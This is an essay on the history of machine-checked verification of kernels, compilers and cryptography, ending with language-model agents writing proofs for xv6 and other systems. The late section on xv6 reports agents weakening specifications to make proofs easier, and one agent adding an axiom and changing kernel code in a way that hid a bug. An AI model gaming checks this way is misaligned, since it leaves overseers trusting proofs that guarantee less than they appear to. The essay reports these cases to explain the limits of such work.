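The prover's logic has no quantifiers, which made this theorem awkward to state. Bevier wanted to say that for every run of the abstract kernel, there is some timing of outside events under which the machine code does the same thing. Since he couldn't write "there is", he defined a function that computes the timing. The abstract kernel handles an incoming character in one step, but the machine code needs many, so the function leaves enough time between events. Informally, the theorem means that KIT is correct as long as interrupts don't arrive too quickly.

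The proof script contained 1,020 definitions and 3,561 lemmas, or almost twelve lemmas per instruction. Many of them had little to do with operating systems. Bevier spent "an inordinate amount of time" on basic facts about numbers, sets and lists, and still wasn't happy with the result. He thought good libraries would have removed much of the difficulty. The proof revealed bugs that testing would probably have missed. In one case, KIT ignored a task's request if an interrupt arrived just after the task had made it.

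KIT had no virtual memory, no shared memory and no way to create new tasks, and it ran on an idealized machine. But it was one of four components that Bevier's colleagues at the company Computational Logic, Inc. verified in the same prover. Bevier, Hunt and colleagues (1989), in *Special Issue on System Verification*, presented them together:

| Component | Verified by |
|---|---|
| FM8502, a processor described down to its logic gates | Warren Hunt |
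| Piton, an assembly language with its assembler and linker | J Moore |
| A compiler for a small language related to Pascal | Bill Young |
| KIT | William Bevier |

The compiler produced Piton code, and the assembler translated it into instructions for the FM8502, so the proofs covered every step from a high-level program to the gates. KIT was not yet part of this chain. Bevier listed a proof for an existing processor among the next steps.

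No factory could make the FM8502, because its design ignored practical limits such as how many gates one output can drive. Hunt and Bishop Brock therefore designed and verified a new processor, the FM9001, and had it manufactured. Moore adapted the assembler and redid its part of the proof. Matt Wilding then wrote and verified a program that plays Nim. Nobody had tested the processor, the assembler or the program in the usual way, and according to Wilding each worked the first time.

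This work came more than a decade before seL4 and CompCert. The languages were small and the systems simple, but people had connected several layers of a computer by machine-checked proof without an LCF-style prover. Klein knew of no serious attempt to verify a larger operating system in the decade after KIT.

### What Isabelle and PVS did not guarantee

Verisoft, a German project that began in 2003, was in some ways a successor to the Computational Logic stack. It used Isabelle/HOL and Norbert Schirmer's language Simpl, which the seL4 project also used. The German government provided €14.8 million for four years. The goal was to prove a single theorem about a whole computer, for example that an email program works correctly on a processor described at the level of gates. A kernel, a simple operating system and a compiler connected the program to the processor.

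The public part of the project took about 30 person-years, more than seL4 took. When Klein surveyed the project, after its four years had ended, around 75% of the proofs were machine-checked. Most of the rest existed on paper, and a successor project was under way. A few small kernel calls were missing, the proof about messages between programs was 90% complete, and the team had not published the final theorem.

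Verisoft had a mature LCF-style prover but spread its effort over a much wider target and made performance a low priority. Its scientific director, Wolfgang Paul, said that a slowdown by a factor of 100 was acceptable if it made verification easier, whereas the seL4 team wanted to stay within 10% of the fastest microkernel. Verisoft's system ran only on its own processor, which hardly anyone used. Klein, who worked on a rival project, regretted this but called Verisoft's correctness statement the most comprehensive of any project in his survey.

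VFiasco, which started in Dresden in 2001, had a target closer to seL4's. Fiasco was a microkernel from the same L4 family, and the team wanted to verify its existing C++ code in PVS. They wrote a translator from C++ to PVS and a model of memory for code that itself controls virtual memory. They also verified Duff's device, a trick that jumps into the middle of a loop. But neither VFiasco nor Robin, a follow-up project on another kernel, verified a significant part of the implementation. Robin finished in 2008 with about 70% of a high-level specification.

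Fiasco was written in C++, a very large language with many irregular features. Interrupts could also arrive almost anywhere in its code, so a proof would have had to consider what they might change at each point. These problems would have arisen even if PVS had a small prover kernel. The seL4 team mostly kept interrupts off inside their kernel. They also concluded from VFiasco that starting from the source code, without a more abstract specification, would be slow and difficult.

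The developers of the Coyotos kernel started by designing a new programming language, BitC, to make kernel code easier to verify. By the time of Klein's survey, they had made progress on the language and the kernel but had not published any proofs about the kernel.

Gernot Heiser, a co-author of the 2009 seL4 paper, wrote in *Operating System Verification for Real Use* (2008) that Isabelle generally worked well, but that the team often pushed it to its limits and had to be able to fix any limitation they ran into. He said that access to the source code was essential and that help from Isabelle's developers in Munich made a big difference. He also thought that a kernel of about 10,000 lines was the most a team could verify, and that the project needed people who understood both kernels and proofs.

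### Leaving the proof to a solver

In the 2010s, several projects relied on SMT solvers for most of the work. Here is the corrected `middle` function in the language Dafny:

```
method Middle(low: int, high: int) returns (m: int)
  requires 0 <= low <= high
  ensures low <= m <= high
{
  m := low + (high - low) / 2;
}
```

Dafny turns the code and the two conditions into a formula, and the solver Z3 proves it, so the user writes no proof. (Dafny's `int` is unbounded, so a realistic version would use a 32-bit type.)

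Loops need more help, because the solver can't try every possible number of rounds. The user has to supply an invariant. For a loop that adds up 1, 2, 3 and so on, the invariant could be that the total after i rounds is i(i + 1)/2. The solver checks that this is true before the loop starts and that one more round preserves it. In large programs, users also have to write lemmas and intermediate claims to guide the solver, and these count as lines of proof.

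Researchers at Microsoft used Dafny for Ironclad, a small software stack with its own kernel, drivers and cryptography, and then for IronFleet, which they presented in 2015. IronFleet's main example is a set of servers that use the Paxos protocol to agree on the order of requests even if some servers fail. The team proved that the servers never contradict each other and that, under suitable conditions, clients eventually get an answer. As in seL4, the team used refinement, with a model of the protocol between the specification and the code. The project took 3.7 person-years and needed about 39,000 lines of proof for 5,000 lines of code.

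In 2017, Luke Nelson and his colleagues at the University of Washington published Hyperkernel, a small Unix-like kernel. They wanted the Z3 solver to prove the code correct without hand-written lemmas, so they designed the kernel with no unbounded loops or recursion. Each system call therefore has a limited number of possible paths, and a tool can turn all of them into a single formula.

This changed what the kernel could offer. In Unix, the call `dup` gives a program a second number for an open file. It must be the lowest unused number, so the kernel has to search a table for it. In Hyperkernel, the program proposes a number and the kernel only checks whether it is free. The search still has to happen, but outside the kernel, where a mistake can't harm other programs.

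Z3 verified the 50 system calls in about 15 minutes on a desktop computer. People still had to write the specification, the relation between it and the kernel's data, and some invariants. The proof did not cover start-up code, and the kernel ran on one processor core with interrupts switched off. seL4 would not fit this design, because deleting a capability in seL4 can require traversing a tree of any depth.

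### Verified cryptography in F*

The largest project of this kind was Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. It aimed to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. Part of the team had built IronFleet in Dafny, and the others had been developing F*, a language that has dependent types like Coq's and sends most of its proof obligations to Z3.

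*Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes a long debate about which language to use. Dafny was more mature and had better error messages, but F* could produce C code and had a more expressive logic, and its developers were on the team and willing to change it. The team chose F*, then spent a significant part of the project's resources on improving it. In their view, tools for low-level verified software on this scale did not exist in 2016, so they had to develop them alongside the software. The seL4 team had also had to develop its tools for verifying C alongside its software a decade earlier.

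Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel contain Everest's verified cryptography. EverParse, a tool that generates verified code for reading data formats, has checked the headers of every network message in part of Microsoft's cloud since 2021. Everest's code base has about 1.3 million lines of F*, and Z3 automatically proves more than 600,000 proof obligations for it.

HACL*, the main cryptographic library, has 245,000 lines of source, including proofs, and produces 135,000 lines of C and assembly. This ratio of about two to one is far below seL4's, partly because of automation and partly because the team often verified one general version of an algorithm and had F* generate many specialized versions from it. In an extreme case, a related project verified 59 variants of a protocol in about 40,000 lines, from which F* could generate more than 3 million lines of C.

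Pointers were much harder. F* originally relied on Z3 to work out which parts of memory a change could affect, and this scaled badly. A library for doubly linked lists took one person more than six months. The team later turned to separation logic, in which a formula can state that two facts concern separate parts of memory, so a change to one part can't affect the other. They wrote tactics to handle this reasoning and left the rest to Z3. By then they had too much old-style code to convert.

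Even a trivial change, such as renaming a variable, may also affect a solver's search enough to make a proof fail. Studies of finished projects in F* and Dafny found that between 2% and 5% of proofs were unstable in this way. Everest's rate was much lower, but only after a lot of work, and new proofs failed more often. Partly for this reason, the team stayed with a 2019 version of Z3 until 2024. Isabelle's Sledgehammer avoids part of this problem because the user can keep a short proof that runs without the outside prover.

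Everest did not finish its proof about the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on keys for a secure connection. The team had a detailed proof on paper and had built a tool in Coq for such proofs, but their priorities shifted before they could connect it to the code. A later project, Bert13, completed such a proof for a Rust program, using F* for some parts and the Coq tool for others.

F* has no small prover kernel, so its users trust its type checker, its translation into formulas, Z3, and the compiler that produces the C code. Ahman and colleagues have counted 26 soundness bugs in F*, three of them still open. They also found six bugs in the compiler. One concerned 8-bit numbers. In F*, (255 + 1) / 2 is 0, because 255 + 1 wraps round to 0. C converts small numbers to a larger type before adding them, so the compiled program returned 128. Ahman and colleagues argue that most soundness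 bugs involve odd programs that people rarely write, and they have yet to see an F* proof trigger a soundness bug in Z3.

### Verus and the help it gets from Rust

Verus applies the same method to programs in Rust, a language whose compiler already controls access to memory. If one part of a Rust program holds a reference to the first element of a list, the compiler doesn't let another part add an element to the list, since this might move the data. Verus can rely on these checks, so Z3 has to prove less about memory. Users have to trust Z3, Verus and the Rust compiler.

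In 2024, Andrea Lattuada and the other developers of Verus, a verification tool for Rust, reported on several systems, including a page table, a memory allocator and a crash-safe storage system. Together they had 6,100 lines of code and 31,000 lines of proof. Atmosphere, a microkernel that University of Utah researchers presented in 2025, needed about 20,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of code. But Ahman and colleagues note that nobody has yet used Verus, or any similar tool for Rust, on a project of Everest's scale.

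### Was an LCF-style prover necessary?

The amount of proof per line of code varies widely, even between projects that used the same prover:

| Software | Tool | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisoft's compiler | Isabelle/HOL | 1,500 | 85,000 | 57 |
| seL4 (2009) | Isabelle/HOL | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| IronFleet | Dafny | 5,000 | 39,000 | 8 |
| CompCert (2009) | Coq | 5,900 | 32,000 | 5 |
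| Verus case studies | Verus | 6,100 | 31,000 | 5 |
| Atmosphere | Verus | 6,000 | 20,000 | 3 |
| HACL* | F* | 135,000 (generated) | 245,000 (all source text) | 2 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because the projects proved different things and counted lines differently. Still, the solver-based tools mostly needed less text. CompCert's low ratio in Coq suggests that the choice of target and language matters too.

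Large verifications did not require an LCF-style prover, since the Computational Logic stack, IronFleet and HACL* all succeeded without one. A small prover kernel gives a stronger reason to believe the result, but Everest's users were evidently willing to accept a weaker one. Ahman and colleagues found that a small trusted base is important but does not always decide whether people adopt verified software.

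A strong prover of some kind seems to have been necessary. In *A Mechanized Program Verifier* (2008), Moore predicted that any attack on the verification problem would fail "unless theorem proving – machine assisted reasoning – is at its heart". Even Hyperkernel depended on a very good solver, and its designers gave up loops so that the solver could handle the kernel. Several of the successful teams could also change their prover when it hindered their work, because they had written it themselves or worked closely with the people who had.

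For a kernel like seL4 in 2005, there were few alternatives to an LCF-style prover. IronFleet and Hyperkernel were still a decade away. The Boyer–Moore logic had no quantifiers, which had already been a nuisance in verifying 300 instructions. PVS might have worked, and VFiasco's difficulties don't rule it out, because they came mainly from C++ and Fiasco's design. Isabelle had practical advantages, such as source code the team could change and a close relationship to HOL, in which Norrish had already defined much of C. Neither advantage depends on a small prover kernel, and a comparably mature prover of another kind could probably have worked too.

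## Were mature tools the real precondition, or was it new theory?

seL4 probably needed a prover about as good as Isabelle. It also needed refinement, and the UCLA team had used refinement thirty years earlier, so being necessary doesn't explain the date. When a proof needs several things, it becomes possible once the last of them arrives. Having one of them doesn't guarantee success either: Verisoft had Isabelle and still missed its schedule. The claim that mature tools made these proofs possible could therefore mean that tools were necessary, that they were sufficient, or that they came last. Tools and theory compete only over which came last, since a proof can need both.

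### A forecast from 2005

Tuch, Klein and Heiser, who later worked on the seL4 verification, argued in *OS Verification -- Now!* (2005) that two trends together made it feasible to verify a real kernel. Provers had matured, and people had used them to verify processors, compilers and the JavaCard platform for smart cards. Small kernels had also become popular again, because companies wanted to run Linux next to critical software, or several operating systems on one machine, and needed something to keep them apart. They thought earlier projects had stopped at the design level because their tools were rudimentary. New theory plays little part in the argument. A complete formal definition of C++ was still a research topic, but they needed only the subset that their code used.

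They had tested the idea on L4, an existing microkernel. The pilot covered about 5% of the source code, the most complex part, which maps pages of memory from one program to another and takes them back. The work took 1.5 person-years and 14,000 lines of specification and proof, and it exposed an inconsistency between the manual and the code that could have led to a security problem. Tuch, a junior PhD student who knew kernels well, learned enough about formal methods within two months to do productive proofs in Isabelle. Separately, a final-year undergraduate wrote a formal specification of L4's calls for threads and messages.

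The team that ran the L4 pilot forecast that verifying the whole kernel would take about 20 person-years, including tool development. Scaling up the pilot's effort would have given 30, so the team must have expected to get faster. They thought 20 was acceptable because building a fast L4 from scratch would take 5 to 10 person-years.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Its size relative to the code was similar to the pilot's. If the 5% of L4 that the pilot covered was about 500 lines, the pilot needed 28 lines of specification and proof per line of code, and seL4 needed 23 lines of proof per line.

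The match somewhat overstates how good the forecast was, because the team verified a new kernel that they could shape to suit the proof, and they left out the assembly and start-up code. Klein and colleagues (2009) say that being able to rearrange the code was essential to finishing in the time available. But the forecast is still evidence about what was missing in 2005. It is hard to see how anyone could have estimated the effort needed to discover a new idea from 5% of the work. The forecasters seem to have known what they would have to do.

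After KIT, the field was quiet for more than a decade. Then VFiasco, Verisoft, Coyotos and seL4 all started between 2001 and 2005. They did not all use the same prover, so no single tool explains the timing. According to Klein's survey, the UCLA team had advised others to wait for better machine aids, and the new projects believed that the aids were now good enough.

After the proof was finished, Klein wrote in *Correct OS kernel?* that most of the verification engineers had no PhD and many had never used a prover before. They learned on the job, which he took as a sign that tools like Isabelle were mature enough. But he explained the failures of the 1970s by saying that machine support was only starting to appear and that mathematical definitions of real programming languages, which are a matter of theory, "were not developed far enough".

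### Two pointers and separation logic

Separation logic, which deals with pointers, is the best candidate for a new theory that arrived just in time. It extends Hoare logic, a 1969 system for proving statements of the form {P} C {Q}. This means that if P is true before command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

A large proof depends on being able to carry facts past commands that don't affect them. If a command changes only the variable a, then b = 3 stays true. Pointers break this rule. Let [x] stand for the contents of the memory cell at address x:

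```
{ [x] = 7 and [y] = 3 }    [x] := 4    { [x] = 4 and [y] = 3 }
{ [y] = 3 }                [x] := 4    { [y] = 3 }
```

The first line is correct because [x] and [y] start with different values, so x and y must be different addresses. The second line is wrong. If x and y are both 1000, the command writes 4 into cell 1000, and [y] is then 4. The command doesn't mention y, so a reader can't tell from its text that [y] might change.

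Adding the condition x ≠ y repairs the second line. With ten pointers, 45 pairs need such a condition. Lists are harder, because two lists can start at different addresses and share a cell further along. Reynolds's *Separation Logic* (2002) gives the example of a short loop that reverses a list. Its invariant has to state that no cell is reachable from both the reversed part and the rest. If the loop should leave another list unchanged, the invariant also has to state that this list shares no cells with either part.

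Separation logic builds this condition into a new connective, ∗, which one can read as "and separately". The formula P ∗ Q is true if the memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and Q true of the other. The formula x ↦ 4 describes a part that consists of the single cell x, containing 4. The example becomes:

```
{ x ↦ anything  ∗  y ↦ 3 }    [x] := 4    { x ↦ 4  ∗  y ↦ 3 }
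```

If x and y were the same address, that cell would have to be in both parts, so the formula on the left already rules this out. The general principle is the frame rule:

```
if    {P} C {Q}
then  {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}      (provided C assigns to no variable in R)
```

A proof about C therefore has to mention only the memory that C uses. The user can add everything else later as R.

Reynolds described the connective in lectures in 1999, building on an idea that Rod Burstall had published in 1972. He judged that the other methods of the intervening three decades were too limited or too complicated and scaled poorly. Peter O'Hearn, who proposed the frame rule, quotes the 2016 Gödel Prize citation in his 2019 review, also titled *Separation Logic*. According to the citation, experts had regarded pointers as an unsolved challenge for 30 years.

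A theory-first account holds only if the two proofs depended on separation logic, and the evidence for that is weak. The dates do fit the account very well. UCLA's tool couldn't handle pointers, separation logic appeared around 2001, and by 2009 there was a verified kernel written in C.

CompCert had little use for separation logic, which is used to prove that a particular program handles its pointers correctly. Leroy's theorem instead relates the source and compiled versions of any program, and it guarantees nothing if the source program misuses a pointer. To prove it, he needed a way to match the memory of one version with the memory of the other.

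seL4 is less clear-cut. According to Klein, Tuch built separation logic into the framework for C, together with an older technique that gives each type of data its own memory. Burstall's 1972 paper is a source for that technique too. Even if the team had used separation logic on every line of C, the C proof took less than 3 of the 11 person-years specific to seL4. Most of the rest went into invariants, and the hardest of these connect objects in different places. For example, if a reply capability for a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread must be waiting for a reply. The frame rule is most useful when two parts of memory have nothing to do with each other, and in a microkernel they often do.

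Adequate rules for reasoning about pointers existed before separation logic, but they were far more complicated than a programmer's picture of what a pointer does. Its inventors wrote in a founding paper, quoted by O'Hearn, that the main difficulty was "not one of finding an in-principle adequate axiomatization of pointer operations". Separation logic made proofs about pointers shorter, much as a better simplifier does. It became important for later projects, including a crash-proof file system verified in Coq and the later stages of Everest.

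### How old were the other ideas?

Refinement was about thirty years old. Klein identifies the UCLA method as data refinement by forward simulation. The seL4 team used the same method but strengthened it so that the proof also rules out crashes. Hoare logic was older still. The KIT proof in 1987 was based on operational semantics, which defines a language by what each step does to the machine's state. McCarthy and Painter had described their small machine in a similar way twenty years earlier.

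Applying these ideas to C was new. Norrish finished his definition of C in 1998, and Tuch published his work on C's memory between 2005 and 2008. Jeremy Dawson's Isabelle library for fixed-size machine words, which the seL4 project also used, dates from 2007. Leroy's group developed their own memory model of blocks and offsets while building CompCert.

This work is hard to classify as either theory or tool-building. Finding the right definitions and proving that they behaved sensibly was theory. But Norrish worked in HOL, Tuch in Isabelle and Leroy in Coq, and their work produced libraries that other proofs could use. A definition of C on paper would have been little help to a team with 200,000 lines of proof to check. Klein's unranked list of what had developed significantly in thirty years is an even mix of tools (proof automation, user interfaces and libraries) and work closer to theory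 (language semantics, program logics, and models of memory and machines).

### Processors, people and money

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives a longer list of causes: faster processors, more automation, more extensive infrastructure, specialized logics, and the decision to write code and proof together. Fisher started HACMS, a program to build drones and other vehicles that resist hacking. DARPA, the US defense research agency, funded it partly because seL4 and CompCert existed. In a later talk, Fisher (2019) named Isabelle/HOL and Coq as examples of this infrastructure.

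Not every item on the list applies to the two proofs. The main evidence for better automation comes from SAT solvers, and seL4's main proof and CompCert's made little or no use of them. On the same 2011 computer, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best solver of 2011 took about 40 seconds, a 25-fold speedup from better algorithms alone. This progress does more to explain Hyperkernel, which left nearly all of its proof to a solver.

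Writing code and proof together clearly mattered. Fisher and colleagues explain that a team working on existing code has to work out which properties the code relies on, while designers of new code already know them and can choose whatever is easier to prove. During the C proof, the seL4 team made 54 changes to the code purely to help the proof. But the UCLA team already thought a system had to be developed with verification in mind, so the idea was old and hadn't been enough.

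Small kernels weren't new either. Klein traces the concept to a system of the 1960s, but the kernels later became faster. Microkernels had a reputation for being slow until L4 in the mid-1990s, and few people would have wanted a verified kernel that slowed everything else down.

Skilled people were scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Tuch and colleagues thought a kernel project needed some of them, and also people who understood kernel performance. Such a project also needed a patient sponsor. Klein's deliberately high estimate for seL4 was 30 person-years at $200,000 each, or $6 million, and the main theorem came only at the end. Sponsors had been this patient before, since work on PSOS went on for ten years.

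The table puts the factors together. The last column is a matter of judgment.

| Factor | Available from | Used by | Could the project have done without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement or simulation proofs | 1970s | Both | No |
| Hoare logic | 1969 | seL4 | Probably not |
| Operational semantics | 1980s at the latest | Both | No |
| A general prover with good automation | 1990s | Both | No, but it need not have been LCF-style |
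| A definition of C inside a prover | 1998 | Both (CompCert wrote its own) | No |
| A usable model of C's memory | Built during the projects | Both | No |
| Separation logic | 2001–2002 | seL4, as part of its C framework | Probably |
| Fast SAT and SMT solvers | 2000s | Neither, or hardly, in the main proof | Yes |
| Computers with enough speed and memory | 1990s, roughly | Both | No |
| Fast microkernels | mid-1990s | seL4 | No, if anyone was to use the result |
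| Code and proof written together | 1970s | Both | Perhaps, at a much higher cost |
| People who could use a prover | Slowly, from the 1980s | Both | No, though newcomers could learn |
| Several years of funding | 1970s, for a few projects | Both | No |

### Were the tools really ready?

The seL4 team spent 9 of their roughly 20 person-years on frameworks, tools and libraries. This looks like a serious problem for the tools-first account, because mature tools would have let the team spend nearly all their time on the kernel. seL4 was not unusual. O'Hearn describes a later project that verified 1,300 lines of a commercial kernel, μC/OS-II, in Coq. The framework took four person-years, the first module took one, and the remaining modules, about 900 lines, took six person-months. More than 70% of the effort went into the framework, although by then Coq was well over twenty years old and separation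 logic was available.

But the seL4 team did not spend the nine person-years building a prover. They could start from Isabelle's logic and simplifier, and because Isabelle is LCF-style, they could add proof tools without first checking that those tools were sound. Much of what they built was reusable, which is partly why they expected a second kernel to take far less effort.

In 2005 no tool was ready to verify a kernel written in C, but one team could turn an existing prover into such a tool within a single project. Tuch and colleagues hadn't claimed more than that, since their 20 person-years included tool development. Fisher and colleagues go further when they write that researchers used to have to invent tools as well as use them, but the seL4 team still had to do both.

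Isabelle/HOL and the version of Coq with inductive types both date from 1991, but large software verifications did not follow for another ten years. This suggests that a general prover was not enough. seL4 also needed a fast microkernel to imitate, a definition of C and a model of C's memory, all of which came later. The definition and the memory model are partly theory, so theory was arguably among the last pieces to arrive. But this theory was a modest application of old principles to an awkward language, and it was developed inside the provers.

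The case for tools is stronger with CompCert, because Leroy used textbook algorithms and familiar kinds of semantics, while Coq's program extraction was still new when he began.

A team that set out to verify a kernel in 1995 would have had Isabelle/HOL and, just about, L4. They would have had to formalize C themselves and work with slower computers, weaker automation and fewer libraries. This would have added years of work, though mostly of the kind the seL4 team did anyway. Klein's survey lists no such attempt, so nobody knows whether it would have failed or only taken more work.

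## What limits large verifications once language models write proofs?

Nearly half the effort on seL4 went into writing the proofs. In 2025 and 2026, language models began to do most of this kind of work, first for single lemmas and then for whole systems. The most capable setups are agents, in which a model can read and edit files, run other programs and choose its next step.

### An agent and a prover

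To prove that n + 0 = n in Coq, an agent might first try `reflexivity`. Coq reports that it can't unify "n" with "n + 0". The agent reads the error, tries induction instead and runs Coq again. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an account of a 2025 trial by the formal methods company Galois, describes the same cycle for Lean. The agent writes a proof, builds the project, reads the errors, works out a likely cause and edits the proof.

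Other systems use the model for only part of this cycle. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a program that builds an Isabelle file, extracts the statements that fail and sends them, with the surrounding text, to a language model. If the model's proof also fails, Sledgehammer tries to fill the gaps. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a search that extends several partial proofs at once while Isabelle checks each step.

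LCF-style provers suit this work because an agent, like a tactic, runs outside the kernel, which checks every proof it produces. If the agent cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the proof fails and it has to try again. Galois points out that the strictness that makes Lean tiring for people also gives an agent detailed feedback, so it can work overnight unsupervised. A small kernel also matters more for agents than for people, because an agent that tries thousands of variants may keep any proof the prover accepts, including an invalid one.

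### What agents take from older proofs

The seL4 proofs are now used to train and test language models. The best result on them in 2024 came from GPT-4, which proved 27% of 340 selected theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved 51.67% of 660 theorems with a model small enough to run locally. They trained it on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with a generated explanation of what the step does. They also gave the model definitions and lemmas related to each test theorem. For a theorem about a function that looks up a list of capabilities, for example, these included a lemma about applying an operation to every element of a list. They excluded the test proofs from the training steps, but the base model may already have seen them because they are public.

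Without such training, even strong models could struggle with seL4's conventions. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* shows two reasoning models that correctly identified a theorem as part of seL4 but misused `wp`, the project's tactic for reasoning backwards through a program.

An agent can also adapt a whole proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes work on CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional programs. A researcher gave Claude Opus 4.6 a published proof about one compiler pass and asked it to prove another pass correct by the same technique. The agent wrote 7,800 lines in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The researcher wrote none of the lines, but explained the reasoning in words when the agent got stuck.

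In Galois's 2025 trial, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, formalized about half of a research paper in 2,535 lines of Lean, but the work probably took longer than it would have by hand. The worst mistakes were misunderstandings that caused no build errors. The agent wrote them into its comments and later relied on those comments.

### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project by amount of proof. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test's entry point is a small program that passes a generated input to part of a library.

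Claude's proofs cover 239 of these fuzz-test entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years.

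*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the proofs in its title. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) identifies the prover as Rocq but puts the total at a billion lines. Even 180 million lines is 900 times the size of the original seL4 proof.

These theorems are much weaker than functional correctness, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy them. They are stronger when a test checks the result itself. For example, if a test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that nothing has changed, the proof covers that assertion too. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that no verified entry point uses.

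The remaining bugs are mostly logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Somebody would have to write the rules down before anyone could prove that software has no such bugs.

### A Unix-like kernel in 102 days

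Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, attempted something closer to seL4 by using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system, in Rocq. Unlike the verified version of seL4, xv6 runs on several processor cores and has a file system inside the kernel. The proof covers the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of RISC-V hardware. It therefore includes the start-up and assembly code, which the original seL4 proof assumed to be correct, and doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

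The main theorem is about what the system can print to the console. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. It may also print nothing, because the theorem doesn't guarantee progress. The theorem doesn't cover confidentiality either. By contrast, seL4's proofs show that every kernel call finishes, and later ones cover confidentiality.

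| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof text | 200,000 lines | 1.27 million lines, plus 0.33 million generated by tools |
| Human effort | about 20 person-years | two people over 102 days |

The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. The agents produced 235 million tokens (pieces of text, typically shorter than a word) and ran for 2,153 hours. This cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The researchers' time was worth more, about $112,000 if both worked full time for 102 days at $200,000 per person-year, the rate Klein used for seL4. That is $17 per line of code, compared with $362 for seL4, a figure that includes its design.

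The theorems differ too much for an exact comparison, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich had advantages that the seL4 team lacked. Both had worked on a verified file system before. They also had Iris, a Rocq framework for separation logic, and a formal model of the processor that RISC-V's standards body maintains. Still, a difference of this size is hard to explain without the agents.

The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but "not at all good" at inventing abstractions. For the file system, their specifications described the contents of individual disk blocks and became too long and fragile to use. The agents could finish once the researchers made the specifications describe files and directories instead. People also had to decide which part of the proof owned which shared data.

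When the researchers had not fully understood a problem, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. They would then stop the agent, discard its work and write a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts. In another case an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug it hadn't noticed.

Using separate agents as reviewers helped. One agent spent about two days revising a design for the cache of disk blocks and kept finding new problems. Two others then reviewed it, and the three exchanged drafts about ten times in a few hours. After that, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

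The project found 11 bugs in xv6. One of them shows why it is not enough to prove that a kernel never crashes. The call `kill(0)` marked an unused process slot as killed, so some future process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's invariants. The researchers noticed it when they had to specify what `kill` does.

### Theorems that mean too little

A prover kernel will accept this lemma, whatever function `middle` is:

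```
Lemma middle_is_seven : forall low high : nat,
  low < high -> high < low -> middle low high = 7.
Proof. intros. lia. Qed.
```

The arithmetic tactic `lia` derives a contradiction from the two conditions because no two numbers satisfy both. The lemma is vacuous, meaning it is true only because it never applies.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a less obvious case. Their agents proved a theorem about crash safety, the property that the file system stays consistent if the power fails:

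```
intended   after a power failure, the machine restarts with the disk
           as the failure left it, and the file system is consistent
proved     after a power failure, the machine restarts with a fresh
           copy of the original disk, and the file system is consistent
```

The two researchers had proved a theorem that guarantees nothing useful about crashes, because in it a new disk replaces any damaged one. Rocq accepted the proof. An agent had recorded the problem in one of many bullet points in a design document, but neither researcher had read that far. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to confirm that every part was finished. They then proved the intended version.

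Agents can also weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Early in the xv6 project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents often changed the specification when the proof was hard. Putting them in separate files made it clear which text agents were allowed to edit. Weak specifications for internal functions also tend to be noticed, because they make the proof of the main theorem fail.

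The main theorem has no such check above it, so people have to read it. Rocq can list every definition that a statement depends on. For the console theorem, these came to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the processor model, which is a lot to read but far fewer than 1.6 million lines. To check that the theorem wasn't satisfied by a system that never prints anything, the researchers ran xv6 in an emulator and typed a command. For the lemma about `middle`, the equivalent check would be to look for two numbers that meet the conditions.

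Not every project can reduce the reading so much. More than 60% of the Lean code in the Galois trial consisted of definitions, and checking them all would have taken a lot of work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake in the trusted definitions that weakened a theorem, although Claude had proved the stronger version anyway. Succinct found most of its problems only after building a tool for reviewing the formal text, and recommends building one early.

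The model of the environment needs checking too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 short test programs on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies with their formal model. For example, their model of the disk handled requests in order, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. They had to correct the model and update the proofs for the disk driver. Errors can also occur in software that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified compression library exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime system.

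### Was specification always the harder part?

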